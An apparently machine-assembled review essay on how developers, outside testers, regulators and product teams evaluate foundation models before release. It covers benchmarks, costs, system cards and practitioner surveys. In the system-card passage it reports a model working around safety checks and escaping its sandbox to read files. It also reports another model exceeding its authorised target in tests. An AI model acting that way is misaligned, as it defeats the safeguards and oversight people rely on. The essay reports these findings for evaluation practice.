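# Efficient evaluation of foundation models before release: what short tests can and cannot tell a deployment team

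## What a release decision needs and what a benchmark gives

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that many people then adapt to different uses. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their breadth makes them hard to test. The developer of a mortgage calculator knows what it is for and can list most of the ways it could fail, whereas a foundation model may draft a lease in one conversation and explain a rash in the next. It can also give different answers to the same request.

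A developer trains a foundation model and releases it. An adopter builds a product or workflow on an existing model, as a bank does when it offers its account holders a chatbot. Both face a release decision, which is whether to release, restrict, delay or reject a new model or version, called the candidate model. The developer can inspect the model as closely as it likes but cannot foresee most of its uses, while the adopter knows its own use well but often has no more access to the model than any other paying customer. Both need to know about reliability, which is how often a system does its task acceptably across the cases and repeated runs that occur in use.

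The most readily available evidence is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The candidate model answers every item, a grader marks each output as acceptable or not, and the score is the share of acceptable outputs. The grader may be a program (for example, one that runs the model's code against a set of tests), a person, or a second model following marking instructions. Developers publish many of these scores when they release a model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counted 40 language benchmarks in the release of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and 43 in the release of Kimi K2.5, also a Chinese model.

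### Ranking versus threshold

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare models' average performance. A release team needs to know whether a particular system will fail rarely enough in its intended use, and at what cost. A ranking cannot settle that, because the top model may still be too unreliable for the job, and a lower-ranked one may be good enough.

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford researcher Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. A score used as a compass only has to point towards improvement, while one used as a certificate has to justify trust at a stated level. The clearest evidence that a score can serve the first use and fail the second is a 2019 experiment that Koyejo retells. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ran existing image-recognition models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14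 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order. The old scores were therefore a good guide for picking a model but a poor basis for promising a client a certain error rate. Koyejo takes this as proof only that the order can survive a change of test, because training aimed at a particular benchmark can scramble the order too.

Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A research team that misreads a benchmark while developing a model loses a training cycle. When an unready system passes a release test, as Koyejo points out, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A product team can protect itself somewhat by running a pilot first, but a regulator who must rule before anyone uses the system often doesn't have that option.

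An invented example shows how a ranking can point to the wrong model. An insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. Model A answers 95% of the test questions correctly and model B 92%, so A wins. But some errors are mere muddles, which cost the insurer about $2 in staff time when the customer rings to ask again, while in others the assistant assures a customer of cover that the policy does not give, and each of those costs about $400. The expected loss per question is the sum, over the kinds of failure, of the failure rate times the cost of the failure:

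expected loss = (rate₁ × cost₁) + (rate₂ × cost₂) + …

| | Muddles | False assurances | Expected loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (95% correct) | 4.0% × $2 = $0.08 | 1.0% × $400 = $4.00 | $4.08 |
| Model B (92% correct) | 7.9% × $2 = $0.16 | 0.1% × $400 = $0.40 | $0.56 |

Over 10,000 questions, A costs the insurer about $40,800 and B about $5,600. B is the better release as long as a false assurance costs more than about $9, so the choice doesn't depend on the $400 figure being exact. If the insurer can afford no more than 50 cents a question, it should release neither, which a ranking of the two could not show. An ordinary benchmark counts every error equally, so the team has to supply the costs itself.

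A's three-point lead may not even be real. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that chance variation in a model's output can move its score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that using a different test harness (the software that presents the questions and collects the answers) can move it by more than 5 points.

### The model and the system built on it

The insurer in the example would release an assistant rather than model A or B alone. The assistant would combine a model with written instructions, a store of policy documents, perhaps a tool for looking up accounts, and a rule for passing hard cases to staff. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express behaviour in use as f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context (users,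 task, supervision). They imagine two clinical products that use the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, medication and allergies before answering. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two products.

That is a thought experiment, but the same researchers also ran a trial with three leading models, four scaffolds and 180 transcripts. One scaffold instructed the model to help users check its answers. It raised one model's score on that measure to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. This finding is harder for a release team to deal with, because it means the team cannot test the model and the scaffolding separately and add up the results.

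*Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* (Butts, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about the performance of AC Transit, a Californian bus operator. Its model has to choose among a few read-only data tools and return a short answer with a timeframe, sometimes with a map or chart. Butts wanted to know whether a cheaper open-weight model could replace Gemini without making the product worse. In Butts's experience, published scores rarely predict performance on so specific a task, and other product teams have the same complaint. Butts therefore wrote a small test of the chatbot itself.

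A system that works well may still not do what its owner wants. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, has published a playbook with two partner organisations that separates four levels of evaluation: how the model performs, whether the product engages users, whether users change what they do, and whether their lives improve. A farming adviser that gives correct answers but that no farmer opens passes only the first level. 林 (2026) reports in *導入生成式AI別只看算力成本 評估模型耗費人力才是預算大頭*, a Taiwanese news article on the playbook, that the non-profit Tabiya lost more than 90% of its users before it adjusted its product and 44% afterwards. A model benchmark would not reveal such a loss of users.

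### Predictive validity

A release team needs a test with predictive validity, which is educational testers' term for how well a test score forecasts the outcome that matters in use. An entrance exam has it if candidates who do well on the exam go on to do well in the course. To measure it for AI systems, evaluators have to record the test scores of several systems or versions, deploy them, record how often each fails in use, and compare the scores with the failure rates. The failure rates are available only after release, so such comparisons are much scarcer than benchmark scores.

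The insurer can use the test to choose between versions if those that give fewer false assurances in testing also give fewer to customers. To decide whether the chosen version is safe enough, it needs the rate in the test to be close to the rate in use, which is a much stronger condition. The ImageNet models would have met the first condition but not the second, even though the new photographs were drawn for the same task, a smaller change than moving from a test set to real customers. Koyejo calls it an open problem to build measurements that predict how general-purpose systems behave in use, though certificates do exist in narrow regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation.

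### Why teams want quick checks

New versions arrive faster than anyone can study them without rushing. The investor Tunguz, in *model release exhaustion*, counts about 20 releases a month from the major laboratories since November 2025. No adopter considers them all, but each adopter has to decide whether to switch when a new version of the model it already uses comes out, and the terms, including price, may change along with the quality. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the price of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

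Adopters also need to test their own changes. If behaviour depends on the scaffolding, a new prompt or tool can make the last test's results invalid. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, describe teams that re-test an agent (a model that acts over many steps, reading files and running commands) after every change to the prompt, scaffold or model, so one development cycle may take dozens of benchmark runs.

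A release decision also needs results well before the launch date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, describes in *Optimal stopping* how evaluations are growing longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from AISI, adds that slow evaluation leaves less time for repairs and deliberation. A team that gets a result the day before launch can still stop the release, but it can't fix the fault in time.

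### What a full evaluation costs

The cost of running a benchmark varies widely with the task. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, cost about $1,679 to run on 11 models. For software agents, Shi and colleagues used the measured cost of running three recent models, Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles costs for a wider range of agent tests, including some that require the agent to train models.

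| Benchmark | What one pass covers | Cost of one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttuneBench | Conversations | About $150 per model on average | *AttuneBench* |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 faults in real software | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software tasks | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
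| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

The last two figures are based on older OpenAI models. The spread on GAIA comes from the choice of model, scaffold and spending limit, and more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. One agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right.

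These prices are all for a single pass. Thirty passes over SWE-bench Verified at $715 each would cost more than $21,000. Measuring reliability costs more because it requires repeated runs of the same task. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured for consistency over eight runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, so running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Some evaluators limit repeated runs to save money. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, uses one run per model, following an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars. The paper also argues that having more than 300 independent tasks should steady the average. That is reasonable for a ranking,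 but a single run cannot show how reliably an agent can repeat its success on a given task.

Long tasks are the most expensive to test. Models process text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and developers charge by the token. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. Evaluators therefore cap the number of tokens, which can make a model look less capable than it is. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer checking whether a model is dangerous could mistake a failure under the cap for inability and underestimate the danger. The capped score may be the right one for an adopter whose product will run under the same cap.

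The *AttuneBench* runs typically took one to three hours per model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the larger evaluations take several days, and Truong, Tu and colleagues say in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* that a model can take hours, days or even weeks to answer a large benchmark. Testing a whole system can be slow because conversations take time. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, requires 1,875 samples per model from conversations of four to five minutes, which would take 125 to 156 hours if run one at a time.

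Grading may cost more than running the model. On PaperBench, a cheap model grader costs $66 per paper and a stronger one costs about $830. Human grading is slower. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that human review of one output from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, one reviewer would need about nine working weeks to grade 200 outputs. The paper also estimates, with low to medium confidence, that the GDPval tasks cost at least $500,000 to create and validate.

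For adopters, the largest cost of evaluation is often the staff time needed to build the test. 林 reports that the non-profit Girl Effect paid $80 in model fees for a comparison that took 28 person-months to set up and run. Audere, a health organisation, pays $500 for each quarterly evaluation but needed more than 12 person-months to build the framework. A shorter test would save Girl Effect part of the $80. Large developers are probably limited more by time than by money. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts thorough evaluation of AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year, which is much less than the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives for training one leading model.

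Whether a team can base a release decision on a test that fits its budget and schedule depends on the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its results predict performance in use. The evidence on this varies greatly in strength. Published records come first and show how developers and governments organise testing before release, followed by interviews and surveys on what product teams say they do. Statistical theory comes next and is used to work out how many cases a claim about reliability needs. Experiments follow, covering shortened benchmarks, the prediction of unmeasured scores, and small tests of reliability in one job. Studies of real users and real work, forecasts checked against live traffic, and reports of releases that passed their tests and then failed come last, because they compare test results with what happened in use. All of this evidence is needed to decide what a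 minimal adequate evaluation should contain.

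## The published record: how developers and governments organise testing before release

Large developers publish two kinds of document about how they test models before release. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and promises precautions for any model that has them. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its test results. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the core of any safety framework as identifying the capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without added precautions, checking for those levels throughout the model's life, and preparing the precautions in advance. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

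These documents are good evidence of a developer's declared procedure but much weaker evidence of how the people in charge decided, because the developer writes them, chooses what to include and publishes them after deciding to release.

They also serve a narrower purpose than an adopter might expect, because the frameworks' thresholds concern catastrophes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave both more correct and more incorrect answers to factual questions than Mythos 5, because it less often declined to answer. An insurer worried about false assurances would want to know that, but no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on it.

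### One release in order

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers the version before the current models and is detailed enough to follow a release from start to finish. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards: Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted organisations.

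Anthropic begins testing before training ends. It evaluates several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training, and then judges the release candidate on that model's results and the trend across the snapshots. Some tests use a "helpful-only" copy that lacks the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out.

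Reports don't always make clear which version of a model produced a result. In the summary of its risk tests, Anthropic states that it ran all of them on the final snapshot. Two pages later it says it used several snapshots, and the experts who probed the model for help with weapons generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only one. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, so the conclusions may well hold, but anyone who read only the summary would be wrong about which version the experts tested. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had a similar fault, and two days after release Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

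Next come the capability tests, which Anthropic compares with its thresholds.

| Risk | What counts as crossing the threshold | Main evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Three automated tests | Treat as crossed and apply safeguards |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading experts | Expert ratings, a team exercise, two biological design tests | Not crossed, but apply extra safeguards |
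| Automated AI research | Replacing all research staff, or dramatically speeding up progress | Staff experience, internal measures, an outside assessment | Not crossed |
| Harmful manipulation | A score in the range for the company's "Tier 2" | A simulated influence campaign | Result inconclusive |

The tests on known weapons have numerical thresholds. On two long virology tasks the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA that evades commercial screening, it met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, but even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

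The judgement on new weapons has no such mark. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Separately, biologists working with specialists in language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had closed much of the gap in expertise. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not replace rare experts, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from them how much better the model would have had to be for Anthropic to conclude otherwise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the November 2026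 card for Mythos 5.2, but agrees with the decision on biology and thinks that the process mostly produces good decisions.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it did not run its older automated tests, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model before release. It also used a test built from real faults that its engineers had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85% on this test, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Anthropic keeps many of its internal measures of research speed secret.

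In the manipulation test, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for the threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models were reaching the top of the test's scale and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both objections are fair, but a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can set aside the test after seeing the score.

Anthropic can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must add precautions, such as classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen) and limits on who gets access. The tests of those precautions are therefore important. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. Without the safeguards of a finished product, Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.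 The safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website improved the results, so an adopter who writes different instructions can't assume the same behaviour.

Behaviour tests check whether a model does things nobody asked it to do. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1 and also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, it found the model working around safety checks. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for a test, to read files outside it. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, mainly because of earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also acknowledges that its evidence on Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than on Mythos 5, because staff had spent less time using the newer model.

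The last step is sign-off, about which little is published. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Release decision process". The contents list of the 5.1 card has no such heading, though Anthropic states that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, examines whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a precaution and to the remaining risk. Where a link is missing, the reader can see the company's judgement but only part of the basis for it, and even a complete chain of reasoning would not show whether anyone had argued for a delay.

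*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, in the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measures how often the model recognises a test but offers little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. This gap particularly affects the behaviour tests.

### What outside testers can do in the time

METR (2026), an organisation that assesses what advanced models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran three tests but relied mainly on its background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final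 text.

METR also stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. It repeated this for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, when it again had ten business days and used five tasks. The card's statement that outside testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's assessment therefore means that an outside group looked at the same question and found nothing to contradict the company, which is useful for an adopter to know but much weaker than an audit.

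More days of testing would not have solved every problem. In June, METR gave Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 hard software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to show one. METR would have needed harder tasks, which take time to build and have to be ready before the model arrives.

Testing earlier gives a developer more time to respond, but the testers see a less finished model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR later completed a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up that research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic had cited the absence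 of a sustained doubling as one reason for judging that model to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed for 5.2. Ten days with a model could not have supplied the evidence needed to settle this dispute, because it concerns the company's research as a whole.

The clearest record of an outside test changing something comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model on this schedule:

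| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different sets of safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them in similar tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. OpenAI released the model 22 days after SecureBio first got access, and the final report came a week after the updated candidates. A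 serious problem found in that last week would have left OpenAI four days to deal with it.

### How OpenAI and Google use their results

OpenAI's thresholds also lead to precautions more than to blocked releases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, says the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already decided to give a group of testers first access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company strengthened its protections and released the model. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a staged release, beginning with a limited set of organisations and reaching all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

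The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two outside testers of the model's behaviour, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for AI self-improvement. These ratings classify how dangerous a model is and determine how heavily OpenAI must guard it. They do not measure how reliably the model works, so an adopter choosing between Astra and Sol would learn very little from them.

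Google DeepMind publishes its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory look at misalignment. Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties in testing "where required or appropriate". That wording leaves Google to decide in each case whether outsiders get time to test and how much.

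### From missing reports in 2025 to frequent releases in 2026

In 2025, the press criticised developers for cutting testing short or failing to report it. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with months in the past. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, despite promises to governments. Google later published a short model card, which critics found meagre, and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

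Testing practice varied widely even among developers who did report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, described in detail, and none of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

The largest American developers now document even minor releases. OpenAI published four safety documents in 75 days: for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, for the *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update on 7 October, for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) and for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Outside testing has also become more common. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding it, amid doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

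One way to keep up is to test minor versions less. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier. An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. Skipping this work is reasonable if the new version resembles the old one, but the developer has to judge that without the results of the skipped work.

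### Duties to test and duties to publish

American state laws have so far focused more on what developers publish about their models than on how they test them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It leaves the choice of tests to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose evidence that later policy can use. Government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims, but the report calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which suggests that the checking is less developed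 than the disclosure.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. An annual audit can examine how a company tests its models, but it will come too late for most individual releases.

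The European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Providers can show compliance through the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the code and the Californian law.

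The US federal arrangement is harder to classify. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. After that, a developer might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary test. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what results would concern it.

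| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models | Report on each model to the AI Office, for signatories of the code |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Tests of the developer's choosing | Framework, report at release, incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Tests of the developer's choosing | Framework, incidents within 72 hours |
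| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027) | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |
| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | None; government access up to 30 days before release | None |

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for a model in ordinary use. The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, so an insurer that builds an assistant on one of their models has more documentation to read but still has to test the assistant.

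### Fixed waiting periods

Some people want the law to guarantee time as well as disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research that makes models more powerful).

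Both waits apply to use inside the company, and neither directly postpones a public release. Internal use matters because a developer's staff use a model before the public does. Anthropic's researchers worked extensively with Mythos 5.1 before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. A test that finishes just before launch is too late to prevent harm from that earlier use.

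The main argument for a fixed period is that a company can't shorten it when a rival announces a launch. If the law imposes the same wait on everyone, no company falls behind its rivals by testing properly. Recent schedules give some idea of how long the wait would need to be. METR's evaluation took ten business days, so a 14-day wait would cover one evaluation of that size but leave no time to act on the results. SecureBio's work took 22 days from first access to release and included one round of finding and repairing a fault. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow several rounds, or time to build harder tasks when a model has solved the existing ones.

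One objection to a waiting period is that a developer could let it pass without testing the model or learning anything. A single period also applies equally to small updates and large advances, and it keeps the old model in use when the new one may be safer. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result carries over to real work, delaying Astra would have reduced safety. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports a political objection from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves.

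A delay before internal use can also deprive the developer of evidence. Anthropic's strongest ground for its judgement on Mythos 5.1 was its staff's experience with the model, which it would not have had under a complete ban on internal use. The 14-day trial avoids most of this problem by restricting only capabilities research. For a public release, it would make more sense for the wait to end once outside testers had examined the actual launch candidate and the developer had answered their findings, rather than after a fixed number of days. Such a rule is harder to write, since somebody other than the developer would have to decide when the answers were good enough.

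## Interviews and surveys: what product teams say they do

Adopters seldom publish how they test their products, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who interviewed or surveyed the people doing the testing. These studies have covered several hundred people since 2024.

### Benchmarks help to rule models out

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who used AI benchmarks at work or had decided against them. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models. A bad score could rule a model out, but a good one was not enough to clear it for release. A research scientist at one company described the team working late nights to find a better version after scores fell shortly before a release. The scientist also grew nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. A software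 developer had never seen a benchmark decide a launch either way. Koyejo, who worked on the study, cites it to support the distinction between compass and certificate.

The academics in the sample were mostly content with benchmarks, since a higher score was itself their goal. People in product and policy work had to make decisions on behalf of real users, and they often found even in-house benchmarks inadequate for that. But only eight of the 19 people worked on products, and those eight include a nurse and a venture capitalist, so this is weak evidence about product teams.

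*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers at the City of Amsterdam. The interviewees could not tell what a leaderboard score would mean for their own use, and even technical staff did not know the common benchmarks. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model and overlook one that would do the job equally well and suit the city better in other ways, such as energy use. The researchers therefore converted the quality scores into ratings from one to five. The ratings are easier to read, but a manager still cannot learn from them how many letters to residents will contain an error.

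The city also had to decide which qualities to test. Its advisory board rated inclusion highest, whereas the 429 users of its internal chatbot who answered a survey cared most about quality and factual accuracy and much less about inclusion. The choice of qualities therefore depends partly on whom the team asks. After board members said in discussion that they could accept a model that failed to answer, provided it was honest about its limits, the researchers began to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

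### People do most of the checking

The fullest description of how teams check their products comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*. They interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to very large companies, and identified ten practices. Four are ways of testing:

- informal "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and judges whether the answers seem right (12 of the 19 interviewees)
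- feedback from users (17)
- review by experts in the field, such as lawyers (15)
- automated tests (13)

Another three concern test design: turning vague ideas of quality into criteria, choosing measures, and making one-off methods reusable. The last three are organizational: agreeing on what to measure, documenting it, and persuading colleagues that evaluation deserves time and money. Only six interviewees described documenting their methods.

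A vibe check can be fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and marked it in a large spreadsheet. An interviewee who worked on legal research found even a tidy measure, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, of little use because the buttons did not show which of several possible problems an answer had.

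Four surveys give some idea of how common manual checking is. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 Microsoft employees and emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 people who responded, the survey directed 182 to its questions on language models. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and analysed survey responses about 86 agents in use or on trial. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of developers and interviews with eight engineers, both conducted by the programming-tools company JetBrains.

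| Survey | Checks by people | Automated checks | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 76.6% reported manual effort | 29.6% had tried running tests on a schedule | 36.3% said teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently |
| Pan and colleagues | 74% had people verify outputs | 52% used a model as grader | 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with expected outputs |
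| Lu and colleagues | 33.3% relied only on inspecting a few sample cases by hand | 11.1% had test data and an automated pipeline | 25.9% had no explicit criteria |
| Sokolov and colleagues | 58% tested by hand | 23% built automated pipelines | 10% had no formal approach |

The questions differed, so the rows can't be compared closely. Only 31 people answered the question behind the two percentages from Pan and colleagues. The Microsoft figures need particular care because van der Maden and colleagues misquote them. The 76.6% is a share of respondents, but they give it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. They also report that only 36.3% have proper evaluation, when that was the share who saw it as lacking. In the Microsoft survey, 46.5% also said teams tend to choose metrics ad hoc.

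In these studies, "human evaluation" can mean testing a system before release or checking its outputs while it is in use. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Under some teams' oversight policies, a model graded each response, and an expert reviewed the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. If an engineer must approve every suggestion an agent makes, the agent can reasonably go live after less testing, but the adopter then pays for the engineer's time for as long as the agent runs.

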